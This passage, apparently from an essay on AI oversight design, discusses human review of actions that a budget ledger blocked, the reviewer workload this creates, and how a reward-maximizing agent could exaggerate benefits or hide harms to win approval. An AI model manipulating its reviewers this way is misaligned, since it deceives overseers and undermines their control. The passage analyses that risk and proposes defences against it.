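If a human reviews refused actions, the agent no longer makes the final trade-off. Suppose it has done A, and the ledger blocks B because it would bring the total to 11. The reviewer might decide that one extra unit is acceptable, which would raise the value from 60 to 110. They can also consider who would be harmed, which the total doesn't show. The ledger should still count the approved action against the budget, as in Wang's design.

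The obvious drawback is the number of decisions people would have to make. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) tested a related arrangement in which a helpful model passes doubtful questions to a more cautious decision rule. At one setting, this halved safety violations and kept 63 percent of the model's helpfulness, but the cautious rule handled about 72 percent of the questions. If people took the place of that rule in a system receiving 1,000 questions a day, they would face about 720 decisions daily and would probably approve many without much thought.

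Human approval also creates an incentive to influence the reviewer. With A done and B refused, approval of B is worth 50 to the agent, so a maximizing agent has a reason to exaggerate B's benefits or play down its harm. The reviewer therefore needs information that the agent didn't write, such as the ledger's estimate of the charge. Giving the agent no reward for getting approval would also help, but the agent might then abandon useful work instead of asking.
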